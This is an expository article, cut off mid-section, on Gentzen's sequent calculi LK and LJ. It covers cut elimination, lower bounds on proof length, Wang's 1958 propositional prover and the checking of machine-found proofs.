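# Automated theorem proving in sequent calculi and the checking of machine-generated reasoning

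## Sequents, inference rules and what counts as a proof

A sequent calculus is a formal system for writing logical proofs. Every line in a proof is a sequent, a statement of the form "if all of these assumptions hold, then at least one of these conclusions holds". A short, fixed list of rules determines which lines may follow from which. The German logician Gerhard Gentzen devised the first two sequent calculi, LK for classical logic and LJ for intuitionistic logic, in his doctoral thesis, published in 1934–35.

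Automated theorem proving is the branch of computer science that builds programs to find proofs, and much of it developed from Gentzen's rules. A program can start from the statement to be proved and apply the rules in reverse until only trivial statements remain. A program can also use the rules to check a proof, and it can be far simpler than the program that found the proof. A proof can therefore support a claim even when nobody has reason to trust the claim's source, and researchers have proposed asking learned systems, including language models, for such proofs. Finding and checking proofs both require an exact definition of proof.

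### Formulas and validity

Take a library in which every book on loan has a due date. Write L(x) for "x is on loan" and D(x) for "x has a due date". The statement about the library becomes

∀x (L(x) → D(x)).

The quantifiers are ∀x ("for every x") and ∃x ("there is an x such that"). The connectives are → ("if … then"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or", which includes the case where both sides hold) and ¬ ("not"). A formula is a basic statement such as L(a), where a names a particular book, or anything built from formulas by adding connectives or putting quantifiers in front. When the inside of a basic statement does not matter, a single letter such as p or q stands for the whole statement. Logic that uses only such letters and connectives is called propositional logic. By convention, p→q is false only when p is true and q is false, so it is true whenever p is false, which surprises newcomers.

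Whether a formula is true depends on what its symbols stand for. An interpretation specifies a non-empty collection of objects, which of those objects each predicate (L or D, say) applies to, and which object each name stands for. A formula is valid when it is true under every interpretation. The library's rule is not valid, since it is false in a library with careless staff. But the formula (∀x (L(x) → D(x)) ∧ L(a)) → ∃x D(x) is valid. It stays true whatever L and D mean, for example if L means "is a whale" and D means "is a mammal".

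In propositional logic, a truth table can establish a claim about all interpretations, at least in principle. Each letter is true or false, so n letters give 2ⁿ rows, and thirty letters give more than a billion. With quantifiers no such table exists, because the collection of objects can have any size, including an infinite one. Checking only finite collections can give the wrong answer. Suppose that nothing outranks itself, and that whenever x outranks y and y outranks z, x outranks z. Every finite collection then contains something that nothing outranks, because moving repeatedly to an object of higher rank must eventually end. This fails for the whole numbers if "outranks" means "is greater than", because every whole number has a greater one. Someone who tested finite collections one after another would never find this exception. A proof is valuable here because it is finite but covers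 all the cases.

### Sequents and the rules of LK

A sequent has the form Γ ⇒ Δ, where Γ and Δ are finite lists of formulas, either of which may be empty. It means that if every formula in Γ holds, at least one formula in Δ holds. A comma therefore means "and" on the left and "or" on the right, so the sequent A, B ⇒ C, D means the same as the formula (A ∧ B) → (C ∨ D). The sequent ⇒ C means that C holds, and A, B ⇒ means that A and B contradict each other. An interpretation refutes a sequent if it makes everything on the left true and everything on the right false, and a sequent is valid if no interpretation refutes it.

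Proofs in LK start from axioms, which are the sequents of the form A ⇒ A. A rule derives every other line from one or two earlier lines, called the premises. Each connective and quantifier has a rule for introducing it on the left side of a sequent and a rule for introducing it on the right.

| Symbol | Left rule | Right rule |
|---|---|---|
| ∧ | from Γ, A, B ⇒ Δ infer Γ, A∧B ⇒ Δ | from Γ ⇒ Δ, A and Γ ⇒ Δ, B infer Γ ⇒ Δ, A∧B |
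| ∨ | from Γ, A ⇒ Δ and Γ, B ⇒ Δ infer Γ, A∨B ⇒ Δ | from Γ ⇒ Δ, A, B infer Γ ⇒ Δ, A∨B |
| → | from Γ ⇒ Δ, A and Γ, B ⇒ Δ infer Γ, A→B ⇒ Δ | from Γ, A ⇒ Δ, B infer Γ ⇒ Δ, A→B |
| ¬ | from Γ ⇒ Δ, A infer Γ, ¬A ⇒ Δ | from Γ, A ⇒ Δ infer Γ ⇒ Δ, ¬A |
| ∀ | from Γ, A(t) ⇒ Δ infer Γ, ∀x A(x) ⇒ Δ | from Γ ⇒ Δ, A(c) infer Γ ⇒ Δ, ∀x A(x) |
| ∃ | from Γ, A(c) ⇒ Δ infer Γ, ∃x A(x) ⇒ Δ | from Γ ⇒ Δ, A(t) infer Γ ⇒ Δ, ∃x A(x) |

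In the quantifier rules, t can be any term (an expression that names an object), but c must be a name that does not occur in the rule's conclusion.

Most of these rules formalize familiar proof steps. The right rule for → is the usual way to prove an "if … then" statement, which is to assume A and derive B. The left rule for ∨ is proof by cases. The left rule for → is for using A→B as an assumption, and it requires two proofs, one of A and one of the goal using B. The negation rules move a formula from one side of the sequent arrow to the other.

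Two further rules change the lists of formulas, regardless of the formulas' structure. Weakening adds a formula to either side, so from Γ ⇒ Δ we can infer Γ, A ⇒ Δ or Γ ⇒ Δ, A. A valid sequent stays valid when we add an unused assumption or an extra alternative among the conclusions. Contraction merges two copies of a formula into one, so from Γ, A, A ⇒ Δ we can infer Γ, A ⇒ Δ, and likewise on the right. This lets a proof use an assumption more than once. For example, a proof may need to apply the library's rule about due dates to two different books, and without contraction we would have to assume the rule twice. LK also has a rule called cut, which lets us prove a lemma and then use it as an assumption, but nothing in this section requires it.

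These rules differ in detail from Gentzen's. Gentzen kept track of the order of formulas and had a rule for swapping neighbours, introduced the two halves of a conjunction one at a time on the left, and let the two premises of the left rule for → have different lists. Weakening and contraction make the two versions interchangeable. Many other versions exist, and the textbook *Basic Proof Theory* (2000) advises readers to treat none as preferred and to pick whichever suits the purpose.

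A proof of a sequent, also called a derivation, is a finite tree with that sequent at the bottom, axioms at the tips, and a rule at every step between. On the page it is easier to number the lines. Here is a proof that some book has a due date, given the library's rule and the fact that book a is on loan:

1. L(a) ⇒ L(a), D(a)  (axiom, then weakening)
2. L(a), D(a) ⇒ D(a)  (axiom, then weakening)
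3. L(a)→D(a), L(a) ⇒ D(a)  (left rule for →, from 1 and 2)
4. ∀x (L(x)→D(x)), L(a) ⇒ D(a)  (left rule for ∀, from 3)
5. ∀x (L(x)→D(x)), L(a) ⇒ ∃x D(x)  (right rule for ∃, from 4)

### Peirce's law, in LK and in LJ

A less obvious example of a valid formula is ((p→q)→p)→p, known as Peirce's law after the American logician Charles Sanders Peirce. Its only connective is →. In a passage reproduced in OeisWiki's *Peirce's law*, Peirce called it "hardly axiomatical" and argued for it from truth values. The formula can be false only if p is false while (p→q)→p is true. But if p is false, then p→q is true, which makes (p→q)→p false, so the formula is always true.

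The proof in LK takes six lines.

1. p ⇒ p  (axiom)
2. p ⇒ p, q  (weakening on the right, from 1)
3. ⇒ p, p→q  (right rule for →, from 2)
4. p ⇒ p  (axiom)
5. (p→q)→p ⇒ p  (left rule for →, from 3 and 4)
6. ⇒ ((p→q)→p)→p  (right rule for →, from 5)

Line 4 repeats line 1 because the proof is a tree, in which each line feeds exactly one step. Line 3 does the real work. It means that either p holds or p→q holds, and LK reaches it without finding out which. In line 5 the left rule for → has A = p→q and B = p, with Γ empty and Δ consisting of p alone. (Under Gentzen's own version of that rule, line 5 would come out as (p→q)→p ⇒ p, p, and a contraction would have to follow.)

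LJ has the same rules, except that no sequent may have more than one formula on the right. Lines 2 and 3 each have two, so the proof above is not an LJ proof. Under this restriction, deriving line 5 by the left rule for → requires the premise ⇒ p→q, with no other formula on the right. LJ can prove this premise only if it can prove p ⇒ q, which is false when p is true and q is false. In LK, the premise also has p on the right, which makes it provable.

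One failed attempt does not rule out a longer LJ proof of Peirce's law, but a truth table with three values does. The lecture notes *Proof theory and constructive logic* use such a table to show that Peirce's law does not follow from two standard axioms for implication, and the same table works for LJ. The values can be explained by considering a mathematician on two successive days who never loses a result once it is proved. A statement has value 1 if the mathematician has it on both days, 2 if only on the second, and 3 if on neither. An implication A→B holds on a given day if, on that day and any later one, B holds whenever A does. Suppose p has value 2 and q has value 3. On the second day p holds and q does not, so p→q fails on both days and has value 3. Then (p→q)→p has value 1, because p→q never holds. But p does not hold on the first day, so Peirce's law fails that day and has value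 2. Every propositional rule of LJ preserves the property that, on each day, the conclusion of a sequent holds if its assumptions do. Anything LJ proves from no assumptions must therefore have value 1, so LJ cannot prove Peirce's law.

The restriction captures a view about what it takes to assert something. Intuitionistic logic grew out of the work of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that a mathematical statement is true only if there is a construction that proves it. On this view, a proof of A∨B has to supply a proof of A or a proof of B, and a proof that something exists has to supply an example. Classical proofs don't have to do this. For example, there is a short classical proof that x to the power y can be rational when x and y are both irrational. If √2 to the power √2 is rational, take x = y = √2. If it is irrational, take it as x and take y = √2, and the result is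 2. An intuitionist would not accept this proof, because it doesn't establish which pair is the example.

The argument about √2 relies on the law of the excluded middle, A∨¬A. LK proves this law in three lines (A ⇒ A, then ⇒ A, ¬A, then ⇒ A∨¬A), and the middle line again has two formulas on the right. In LJ, the right rule for ∨ can derive ⇒ A∨¬A only from ⇒ A or from ⇒ ¬A, and for an arbitrary A neither is provable.

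### Soundness and completeness

A calculus is sound if every sequent it proves is valid. It is complete if it proves every valid sequent.

LK is sound because if an interpretation refutes the conclusion of a rule, some interpretation refutes one of its premises. Suppose an interpretation refutes the conclusion of the left rule for →. It then makes Γ and A→B true and everything in Δ false. Since A→B is true, either A is false, and the interpretation refutes the premise Γ ⇒ Δ, A, or B is true, and it refutes the premise Γ, B ⇒ Δ. The other rules work the same way, although for the two that use a new name we may have to change what the name stands for. So if an interpretation refuted the last line of a proof, we could work upwards to an axiom A ⇒ A that some interpretation refutes. This is impossible, because no interpretation makes A both true and false. Soundness guarantees that the conclusion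 follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true. If a proof assumes that the library gives every borrowed book a due date, the librarians still have to check whether it does.

Completeness is harder to prove. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Development of Proof Theory*, Kurt Gödel established it in 1929 for an axiom system that David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had published the year before. Gentzen's *Investigations into Logical Deduction* (1969), the English translation of his thesis, proves that LK derives the same formulas as a Hilbert-type system, so the result carries over to LK. Every valid formula of first-order logic, the logic of the connectives and quantifiers above, therefore has a finite proof in LK. In 1936 Alonzo Church proved that no procedure can decide, for every first-order formula, whether it is valid.

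LJ is also classically sound, since every LJ proof is an LK proof. It is not classically complete, because it cannot prove Peirce's law. Gentzen may not have thought about completeness in quite these terms. Franks argues in *Cut as Consequence* that Gentzen's conception of logic differed from the one now dominant, and that the structure of the sequent calculi made it possible to treat completeness as a question about how a system's rules relate to one another, without appealing to interpretations.

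### Why Gentzen introduced the calculus

Earlier logicians, from Gottlob Frege in 1879 to Hilbert in the 1920s, wrote proofs in an axiomatic style. A Hilbert-style system has axioms and very few rules, the main one being modus ponens, the step from A and A→B to B. Each line of a proof is a logical truth on its own. Such a system is simple to describe but awkward to use. An example is the usual proof of p→p from the axiom patterns A→(B→A) and (A→(B→C))→((A→B)→(A→C)), the same two to which the lecture notes applied the three-valued table. The proof runs as follows.

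1. (p→((p→p)→p)) → ((p→(p→p)) → (p→p))  (second pattern)
2. p→((p→p)→p)  (first pattern)
3. (p→(p→p)) → (p→p)  (modus ponens, from 2 and 1)
4. p→(p→p)  (first pattern)
5. p→p  (modus ponens, from 4 and 3)

LK needs the axiom p ⇒ p and one use of the right rule for →.

Gentzen found the axiomatic systems "rather far removed" from the way mathematicians argue, so he first built natural deduction, a calculus meant to be closer to their practice. Proofs in natural deduction begin from assumptions. To prove A→B, one assumes A, derives B, and discharges the assumption, so the result no longer depends on it. Each connective has an introduction rule for proving statements that contain it and an elimination rule for using them.

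Gentzen wanted to prove a general theorem that every logical proof can be put into a form without detours. Natural deduction suited this theorem for intuitionistic logic, but for classical logic he had to add the excluded middle as an extra starting point, and it fitted neither the introduction rules nor the elimination rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Gentzen invented the sequent calculus because he could not prove the theorem for the classical version. With several formulas allowed on the right, the excluded middle needs no special treatment, and a single proof of the theorem covers LK and, as a special case, LJ. Gentzen had also written a detailed proof for intuitionistic natural deduction, but he no longer needed it, and it lay among the papers of the logician Paul Bernays until 2005. In *Gentzen's proof systems*, von Plato describes natural deduction and the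 sequent calculus as byproducts of a programme to prove that arithmetic and analysis are free of contradiction.

### Checking a proof

A sequent includes its assumptions, whereas in natural deduction the assumptions on which a line depends are at the tips of the tree, which may be far away. Checking a line in a sequent proof therefore requires only that line, the premises it cites and the rule. For example, line 5 of the proof of Peirce's law cites the left rule for →, whose conclusion has the pattern Γ, A→B ⇒ Δ. Matching the pattern against (p→q)→p ⇒ p gives A = p→q, B = p and Δ = p, so the premises must be ⇒ p, p→q and p ⇒ p, which are lines 3 and 4. The check requires no understanding of Peirce's law, and it always ends because the list of patterns and the proof are both finite. Even a small teaching program can do it. *Minimal Sequent Calculus for Teaching First-Order Logic* (Villadsen,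 2025) describes MiniCalc, a web app that covers all of first-order logic with twelve named rules. Its sequents are single lists in which negated formulas serve as the left side, and its axiom rule requires an unnegated formula at the head of the list. In one example, the user has left out the step that reorders the list, and the program displays "Positive formula is not the first (line 6, column 1)". MiniCalc labels the message a warning because the app might contain a bug, and for graded work Villadsen accepts only the version of a proof written for Isabelle, an established proof-checking program.

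## Removing lemmas from proofs, and what it costs

The LK rules for connectives and quantifiers build formulas out of smaller ones. Cut, the remaining rule, makes a formula disappear:

from Γ ⇒ Δ, A and Γ, A ⇒ Δ infer Γ ⇒ Δ.

The proof above the left premise proves a lemma A, and the proof above the right premise uses A as an assumption. For example, to derive a ≤ c+1 from a ≤ b and b ≤ c, we can first prove a ≤ c and then use it, so the cut formula A is a ≤ c. The cut rule is sound because an interpretation that refutes the conclusion also refutes the left premise if it makes A false, or the right premise if it makes A true.

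Cut causes trouble for backward search, which builds a proof from the goal towards the axioms. To apply the left rule for → backward, a program picks a formula A→B in the goal, which determines the two premises. The quantifier rules leave a term to choose, but they fix the rest of the formula. To apply cut backward, the program has to supply the cut formula C, which may be unrelated to the goal. As Buss (1998) explains in *An Introduction to Proof Theory*, a search for a proof that ends in a cut has to consider every formula C and try to prove both Γ ⇒ Δ, C and Γ, C ⇒ Δ. There are infinitely many formulas, so the search has infinitely many branches at every step.

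### Gentzen's cut-elimination theorem

Gentzen's *Hauptsatz* (main theorem) states that every sequent provable in LK with cut is also provable without it. The same holds for LJ.

Every sequent provable in LK has a cut-free proof, because provable sequents are valid and LK is complete even without cut. But, as Buss points out, this argument gives no method for turning a particular proof into a cut-free one. Gentzen's argument provides a method, which is to take a cut that has no other cut above it, rearrange the proof around it until that cut is gone, and then move on to the next.

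Aryal (2026) tracks two numbers in *Studying proof data with proof theory* to show that the rearranging ends. The first is the rank of the cut formula, which is 0 for a basic statement and goes up by one with each layer of connectives or quantifiers. The second is the sum of the heights of the two subproofs, where the height is the length of the longest branch. Each rearrangement either lowers the rank, or keeps the rank and lowers the sum. The heights may grow a lot when the rank falls, but the rank can fall only finitely often, and at a fixed rank the sum can fall only finitely often.

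The rank falls when both subproofs end by introducing the cut formula. Suppose it is A∧B. The right rule for ∧ then derived Γ ⇒ Δ, A∧B from lines 1 and 2 below, and the left rule derived Γ, A∧B ⇒ Δ from line 3. We can go straight from these three lines to the conclusion, without ever forming A∧B:

1. Γ ⇒ Δ, A
2. Γ ⇒ Δ, B
3. Γ, A, B ⇒ Δ
4. Γ, A ⇒ Δ, B  (weakening, from 2)
5. Γ, A ⇒ Δ  (cut on B, from 4 and 3)
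6. Γ ⇒ Δ  (cut on A, from 1 and 5)

This step replaces one cut with two, but both are on smaller formulas. A cut on an atomic formula cannot be reduced this way, and it disappears when it reaches an axiom. If one premise is the axiom A ⇒ A, the other premise is already the desired conclusion, apart from weakening or contraction.

In the remaining cases, the last step of a subproof did something unrelated to the cut formula, and we move the cut above that step. This is easiest to see with Gentzen's own version of cut, which lets the premises have different lists: from Γ ⇒ Δ, A and Π, A ⇒ Λ infer Γ, Π ⇒ Δ, Λ. Suppose the left premise is Γ, C∨D ⇒ Δ, A, and the left rule for ∨ derived it from Γ, C ⇒ Δ, A and Γ, D ⇒ Δ, A. We cut each of these against Π, A ⇒ Λ instead and apply the rule for ∨ afterwards:

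1. Γ, C, Π ⇒ Δ, Λ  (cut on A)
2. Γ, D, Π ⇒ Δ, Λ  (cut on A)
3. Γ, C∨D, Π ⇒ Δ, Λ  (left rule for ∨, from 1 and 2)

Each new cut has the same cut formula but a shorter left subproof. The proof of Π, A ⇒ Λ now appears twice.

Contraction also makes us copy proofs. Miller (2024), in *Focusing Gentzen's sequent calculus*, writes out the case in which the right premise Π, A ⇒ Λ came from Π, A, A ⇒ Λ. We then have to cut twice against the same proof of A, so a lemma used twice gets proved twice. The second cut has the first one above it, so the heights may not fall. Gentzen avoided this problem with a more general rule that removes all copies of A at once.

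### The subformula property

A subformula of a formula is the formula itself or any formula from which it is built. In every rule of LK except cut, each formula in a premise is a subformula of some formula in the conclusion. A cut-free proof therefore contains only subformulas of formulas in the sequent at the bottom. With quantifiers, we also have to count instances as subformulas, so A(t) is a subformula of ∀x A(x) for every term t.

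In propositional logic, this leaves only finitely many formulas to consider. Peirce's law, ((p→q)→p)→p, has five subformulas: itself, (p→q)→p, p→q, p and q. If we ignore order and repetition, there are 2⁵ possible left sides and 2⁵ possible right sides, so at most 1,024 sequents can occur in a cut-free proof. Buss also bounds the length of the proof: a valid propositional sequent with m connectives has a cut-free proof with fewer than 2ᵐ uses of the connective rules. For Peirce's law this means fewer than eight, and the proof given earlier has three. In first-order logic the number of formulas can be infinite, because there may be infinitely many terms t, but the search only has to choose terms, not whole formulas.

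Cut elimination also shows that LK is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a formula and its negation. Suppose it proved both ⇒ A and ⇒ ¬A. The left rule for ¬ turns ⇒ A into ¬A ⇒, and a cut on ¬A then gives the empty sequent, which has nothing on either side. By Gentzen's theorem, the empty sequent would have a cut-free proof. But it is not an axiom, and every rule other than cut puts at least one formula in its conclusion, so no such proof exists. Soundness also implies consistency, since every interpretation refutes the empty sequent, but that argument refers to interpretations, which may be infinite. Gentzen's argument involves only rearranging finite trees, which mattered to him because he hoped to prove arithmetic consistent by similar means.

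### How long cut-free proofs can get

A procedure that copies subproofs can make a proof much longer. Buss shows that a proof with s steps (not counting weakening and contraction) can be converted into one with fewer than 2^(2^s) steps and no cuts of the highest rank. Cuts of lower rank remain, and removing the next layer adds two more exponentials, so the bound on the length of the final proof is a tower of exponentials whose height depends on the rank of the lemmas.

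The tower function T starts at T(0) = 0 and satisfies T(n+1) = 2^T(n). Its first values are 0, 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. The next, T(6), is 2^65,536, which has 19,729 digits. The number of digits in T(7) is itself a 19,728-digit number.

In 1979 two logicians showed that no procedure can avoid this growth. In *Lower bounds on Herbrand's theorem*, Statman (1979) studied a related way of removing quantifier steps, which replaces a proof of ∃x B(x), where B has no quantifiers, with a proof of a disjunction of finitely many instances, B(t₁) ∨ … ∨ B(tₘ). Statman proved that no elementary function bounds the growth. The elementary functions include every tower of exponentials of fixed height, so the growth eventually exceeds every such tower.

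Orevkov (1979), in *Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination*, gave a sequence of formulas whose LK proofs with cut grow only linearly, while no elementary function bounds the length of their cut-free proofs. If we read Orevkov's P(x, y, z) as x + 2^y = z, the k-th formula states that one can start from zero and apply the function n ↦ 2^n k+1 times. The sixth formula has a proof with cut of at most 253 sequents. Resolution, a search method that combines clauses, needs at least 10^19200 clauses to refute the formula's negation.

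*Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination* (Buss, 2012) gives a construction that shows why removing lemmas can make a proof longer. The goal is to prove I(T(n)) from I(0), ∀x (I(x) → I(x+1)) and basic axioms for arithmetic. A cut-free proof, which uses no lemmas, has to reach T(n) one number at a time. Suppose it contained fewer than T(n) instances of I(x) → I(x+1). Then the instance I(m) → I(m+1) would be missing for some m below T(n). If we interpret I(x) as "x is at most m", I(0) and every instance in the proof are true but I(T(n)) is false, which contradicts soundness. So the cut-free proof has at least T(n) steps.

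Lemmas let us reach large numbers in fewer steps. Let J(x) be the formula ∀y (I(y) → I(y + 2^x)), which means that adding 2^x to a number in I gives another number in I. J(0) follows from the second assumption, because 2^0 = 1. If J(x) holds then so does J(x+1), because adding 2^(x+1) is the same as adding 2^x twice. So J satisfies the two conditions we assumed for I. J(x) also implies I(2^x), since we can take y = 0.

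We can now do the same to J by defining K(x) as ∀y (J(y) → J(y + 2^x)). K also satisfies the two conditions, and K(x) gives J(2^x), which gives I(2^(2^x)). Each further layer adds an exponential, so n layers are enough to prove I(T(n)), and five are enough for I(65,536). The formulas double in length with each layer if we write them out in full, but Buss notes that other ways of expressing them keep the whole proof to polynomial size. J, K and the later formulas are not subformulas of the assumptions or the goal, so a cut-free proof cannot contain them.

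Buss improved the lower bound to a tower of height d minus a constant, where d is the greatest rank of the lemmas. The best known elimination procedures give an upper bound of a tower of height d+1, so better procedures could reduce the height by at most a constant.

### Boolos's argument for keeping cut

*Don't eliminate cut* (Boolos 1984) uses an example of this kind to argue about which proof systems are usable. According to Aryal, the example is a valid first-order inference that can be derived in a few pages in a standard natural deduction system, by proving a handful of lemmas and then applying them. Any derivation in a standard cut-free system would be too long to write down in the physical universe, so nobody could check one, even though Gentzen's theorem guarantees that one exists.

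The cut-free system Boolos had in mind was the method of trees, in which one assumes that the conclusion is false and splits into cases until each case ends in a contradiction. Heck (2022) quotes Boolos in *Explosion and Cut Required* as saying that natural deduction is better than trees mainly because it allows lemmas, and less because it resembles ordinary reasoning. Boolos later published a different example in "A Curious Inference". According to Heck, its first-order derivations are impossibly long even with lemmas, but it has a manageable derivation in second-order logic, which also has quantifiers over properties. How much a lemma can shorten a proof therefore depends on what the language can express.

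Ordinary proofs are much less extreme than these examples. Aryal measured the lemmas in mathlib, the main library of mathematics for the proof-checking program Lean, and found that 74% of them are used only once. Removing such a lemma moves its proof without copying it. If a lemma's proof has size p and the lemma is used u times, keeping it shortens the whole proof only when (u−1)p is greater than u+1. Some mathlib proofs contain hundreds of nested lemmas, and their cut-free forms would be between 2³⁰⁰ and 2⁴⁵⁰ times as large, which is far below Boolos's case but still far too large to write out.

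Aryal made the same measurements on a sample of 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written Lean proofs. In that sample, 40% of the proofs would be shorter without their intermediate claims, compared with 13% in mathlib. Editing may explain part of the difference, since mathlib's reviewers shorten proofs before accepting them. A lemma that saves no space can still make a proof easier to follow.

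### The gap in propositional logic

In propositional logic, removing cuts can make a proof exponentially longer, but no worse than that. Buss's 1998 chapter shows that a proof with n steps, not counting weakening and contraction, has a cut-free version with at most 2ⁿ. *A Subatomic Proof System for Decision Trees* (2021) describes a sequence of valid formulas, due to Statman, that have polynomial-size proofs with cut but only exponential-size proofs without it, when proofs are written as trees.

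The towers arise only with quantifiers. J is a useful lemma because it covers every y, so a proof can apply it to larger and larger numbers. A propositional lemma has no variable to fill in, so using it again only repeats the same statement.

### Analytic cut

If a prover searches without cut, the goal limits what it has to try, but the shortest proof may be too long to find or even to store. Allowing cut may make a short proof possible, but the program then has to invent the lemmas. Buss wrote in 1998 that nobody had managed to choose cut formulas well enough for this to work in practice.

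One compromise is analytic cut, which allows cuts only on subformulas of the goal. Raymond Smullyan had remarked that the important feature of cut-free proofs is the subformula property rather than the absence of cuts, and analytic cut preserves that property. In *Investigations into the Complexity of Some Propositional Calculi*, D'Agostino (1990) studied one such system, KE, which Marco Mondadori had proposed. KE's only branching rule splits a proof into two cases, one where a chosen formula A is true and one where it is false.

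One of D'Agostino's examples is the contradictory set p∨q, p∨¬q, ¬p∨r, ¬p∨¬r. A cut-free proof might begin by splitting p∨q. In the case for p, the last two formulas yield r and ¬r, a contradiction. In the case for q, the formula p∨¬q yields p, and we have to derive the contradiction from p again. If we start with a cut on p instead, we refute p only once. In the other case p is false, so the first two formulas yield q and ¬q, which is also a contradiction.

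Here the repetition adds a few lines, but it can multiply when such cases are nested. D'Agostino proved that KE can reproduce any proof by the method of trees with at most a linear increase in size. But for some families of formulas, the size of tree proofs grows faster than any polynomial in the size of KE proofs.

Analytic cut does not help with the towers, because J is not a subformula of anything in the problem. Harvey Friedman, whom Heck also quotes, estimates that proving induction holds up to a tower of eight 2s takes about ten pages of ordinary mathematics. He says that a proof satisfying any reasonable version of the subformula property would not fit in the solar system. To find the short proof, a program must generate formulas that are not in the goal. In *Equal Rights for the Cut*, Finger and Gabbay look for non-analytic cuts that a program can compute efficiently, and some recent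 provers use language models to propose lemmas.

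## Backward search in propositional logic

The rules of LK without cut give a decision procedure for classical propositional logic, which is a program that always stops and correctly reports whether any given sequent is valid. The program starts from the goal and treats each sequent it reaches as follows.

1. If some letter stands by itself on both sides, close this branch.
2. If no letter does, and no formula contains a connective, stop and report that the goal is not valid.
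3. Otherwise, choose any formula that contains a connective, apply its rule backward, and treat each premise in the same way.

If every branch closes, the tree becomes a proof once we add the weakening steps that derive the longer sequents at its leaves from p ⇒ p.

### Why the search never has to go back

The program can make any choice in step 3 and never has to undo it, because the rules are invertible. Iemhoff (2020), in *The G4i analogue of a G3i sequent calculus*, calls a rule invertible if the premises are derivable whenever the conclusion is. For example, the left rule for → has premises Γ ⇒ Δ, A and Γ, B ⇒ Δ, and conclusion Γ, A→B ⇒ Δ. An interpretation that refutes the first premise makes A false, and one that refutes the second makes B true. Either way, A→B is true, so the interpretation also refutes the conclusion. So if the conclusion is valid, both premises are valid, and both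 have proofs because LK is complete without cut. The same argument works for the other propositional rules in the table.

Some of Gentzen's rules aren't invertible. His left rule for ∧ introduces one half of the conjunction at a time, so a program working backward from p∧q ⇒ q must choose which half to keep. If it keeps p, it reaches p ⇒ q, which has no proof, and it must backtrack to the choice and try q. The rule in the table keeps both halves, so there is no choice to make. Weakening isn't invertible either, since applying it backward deletes a formula that the proof may need. The procedure avoids this by deleting nothing until a branch closes. It also doesn't need contraction to keep a spare copy of a formula, because an invertible rule loses no information when it replaces the formula with its parts.

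A calculus is confluent if no permitted step can prevent a provable goal from being proved. Zohar, Tishkovsky and colleagues point out in *Automating Automated Reasoning* that a prover for such a calculus can apply the rules in any order without backtracking. The order still affects the size of the tree. Postponing rules with two premises usually keeps it smaller, because any step left until after a split may have to be done in both branches.

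The procedure terminates because every premise contains fewer connectives than the conclusion. If the goal has k connectives, no branch can have more than k steps.

### Countermodels

The formula (p→q)→(q→p) confuses an implication with its converse. Here is the search, with the goal first:

1. ⇒ (p→q)→(q→p)
2. p→q ⇒ q→p  (right rule for →, backward from 1)
3. p→q, q ⇒ p  (right rule for →, backward from 2)
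4. q ⇒ p, p  (left rule for →, backward from 3)
5. q, q ⇒ p  (the other premise of the same step)

Lines 4 and 5 contain only letters, and neither has a letter on both sides. The interpretation that makes q true and p false refutes line 4. As shown above, an interpretation that refutes a premise also refutes the conclusion, so this one refutes lines 3, 2 and 1 in turn. We can also check directly that p→q is true, because p is false, and that q→p is false, so the whole formula is false. A failed search therefore produces a countermodel, an interpretation that anyone can check without trusting the program.

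A program that finishes every branch, instead of stopping at the first open one, finds all the open sequents at the tips, which taken together are equivalent to the goal. In this example, both open sequents amount to q→p, so (p→q)→(q→p) is true in exactly the same cases as q→p.

### Wang's program

In the summer of 1958 the logician Hao Wang programmed this procedure on an IBM 704 and tried it on *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (Wang, 1960) reports that the program proved all of the roughly 220 propositional theorems in the book's first five chapters, counting axioms and definitions as theorems to be proved, in about 37 minutes. Most of that time was spent reading cards and printing, and the calculation itself took less than three minutes.

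The program had about 1,000 lines and always worked on the leftmost connective. One of the theorems, number 2.45 in the book, amounts to ¬(p∨q) ⇒ ¬p. Moving the negated formulas across the arrow gives p ⇒ p∨q, and the right rule for ∨ then gives p ⇒ p, q, which closes because p appears on both sides.

Wang compared the results with those of LT, a program by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon that searched by heuristics, without a guarantee of success. LT had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems. It took 12 minutes to prove theorem 2.45, while Wang's program took about three seconds, though the two ran on different machines, so the times are not strictly comparable. A complete procedure such as Wang's can also prove every valid formula. Newell, Shaw and Simon had estimated that one automatic procedure would need thousands of years to prove theorem 2.45. Wang replied that they had picked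 a particularly inefficient procedure.

Davis (2011), in *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?*, adds that the program received only the statements of the theorems, so it did not check Whitehead and Russell's own proofs. It did not follow their methods either. Whitehead and Russell had used laws about quantifiers to prove theorem 13.3. When another of Wang's programs proved it by propositional rules alone, Wang at first suspected a bug, but the theorem turned out to be propositional.

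### The exponential worst case

Each rule with two premises can double the number of branches, so a goal with k connectives can lead to a tree of 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 sequents. Wang gives an example with 13 occurrences of "if and only if", a connective whose rules both have two premises. The complete proof has 2¹⁴ − 1 = 16,383 lines, and Wang estimated that printing it would take about five hours. The theorem's truth table has only eight rows, because the theorem contains three different letters. The program still needed little memory, because it worked on one branch at a time and never had more than 13 sequents waiting.

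Other methods do better on many formulas, but a method that is fast on all of them would settle a famous open problem. A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. "Is this formula invalid?" is such a question, and a countermodel is the certificate. Validity is the opposite question, so it belongs to the class co-NP. It is also co-NP-complete, meaning that a program can translate every other question in co-NP into a question about validity in polynomial time. A polynomial-time test for validity would therefore show that P = NP, where P is the class of questions that a program can answer in polynomial time. In late November 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) described a public attempt on the problem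 by AI agents and reported that it was still open. A few days later, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) covered rumours of unpublished AI results, but nobody has published a solution.

A cleverer search may not be enough, because the proofs may be too long. Santos, Vieira and Haeusler (2020) state in *A Sequent Calculus Proof Search Procedure and Counter-model Generation* that NP equals co-NP exactly when some proof system gives every valid classical formula a proof of polynomial size that a program can check in polynomial time. If the two classes differ, then in every proof system, with or without cut, the shortest proofs of some valid formulas grow faster than any polynomial.

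### Loops in intuitionistic search

LJ allows at most one formula on the right, and some of its rules are no longer invertible. To prove A∨B, a program has to choose A or B. To use A→B for a goal C, it has to prove A without keeping C on the right. The program may therefore have to backtrack.

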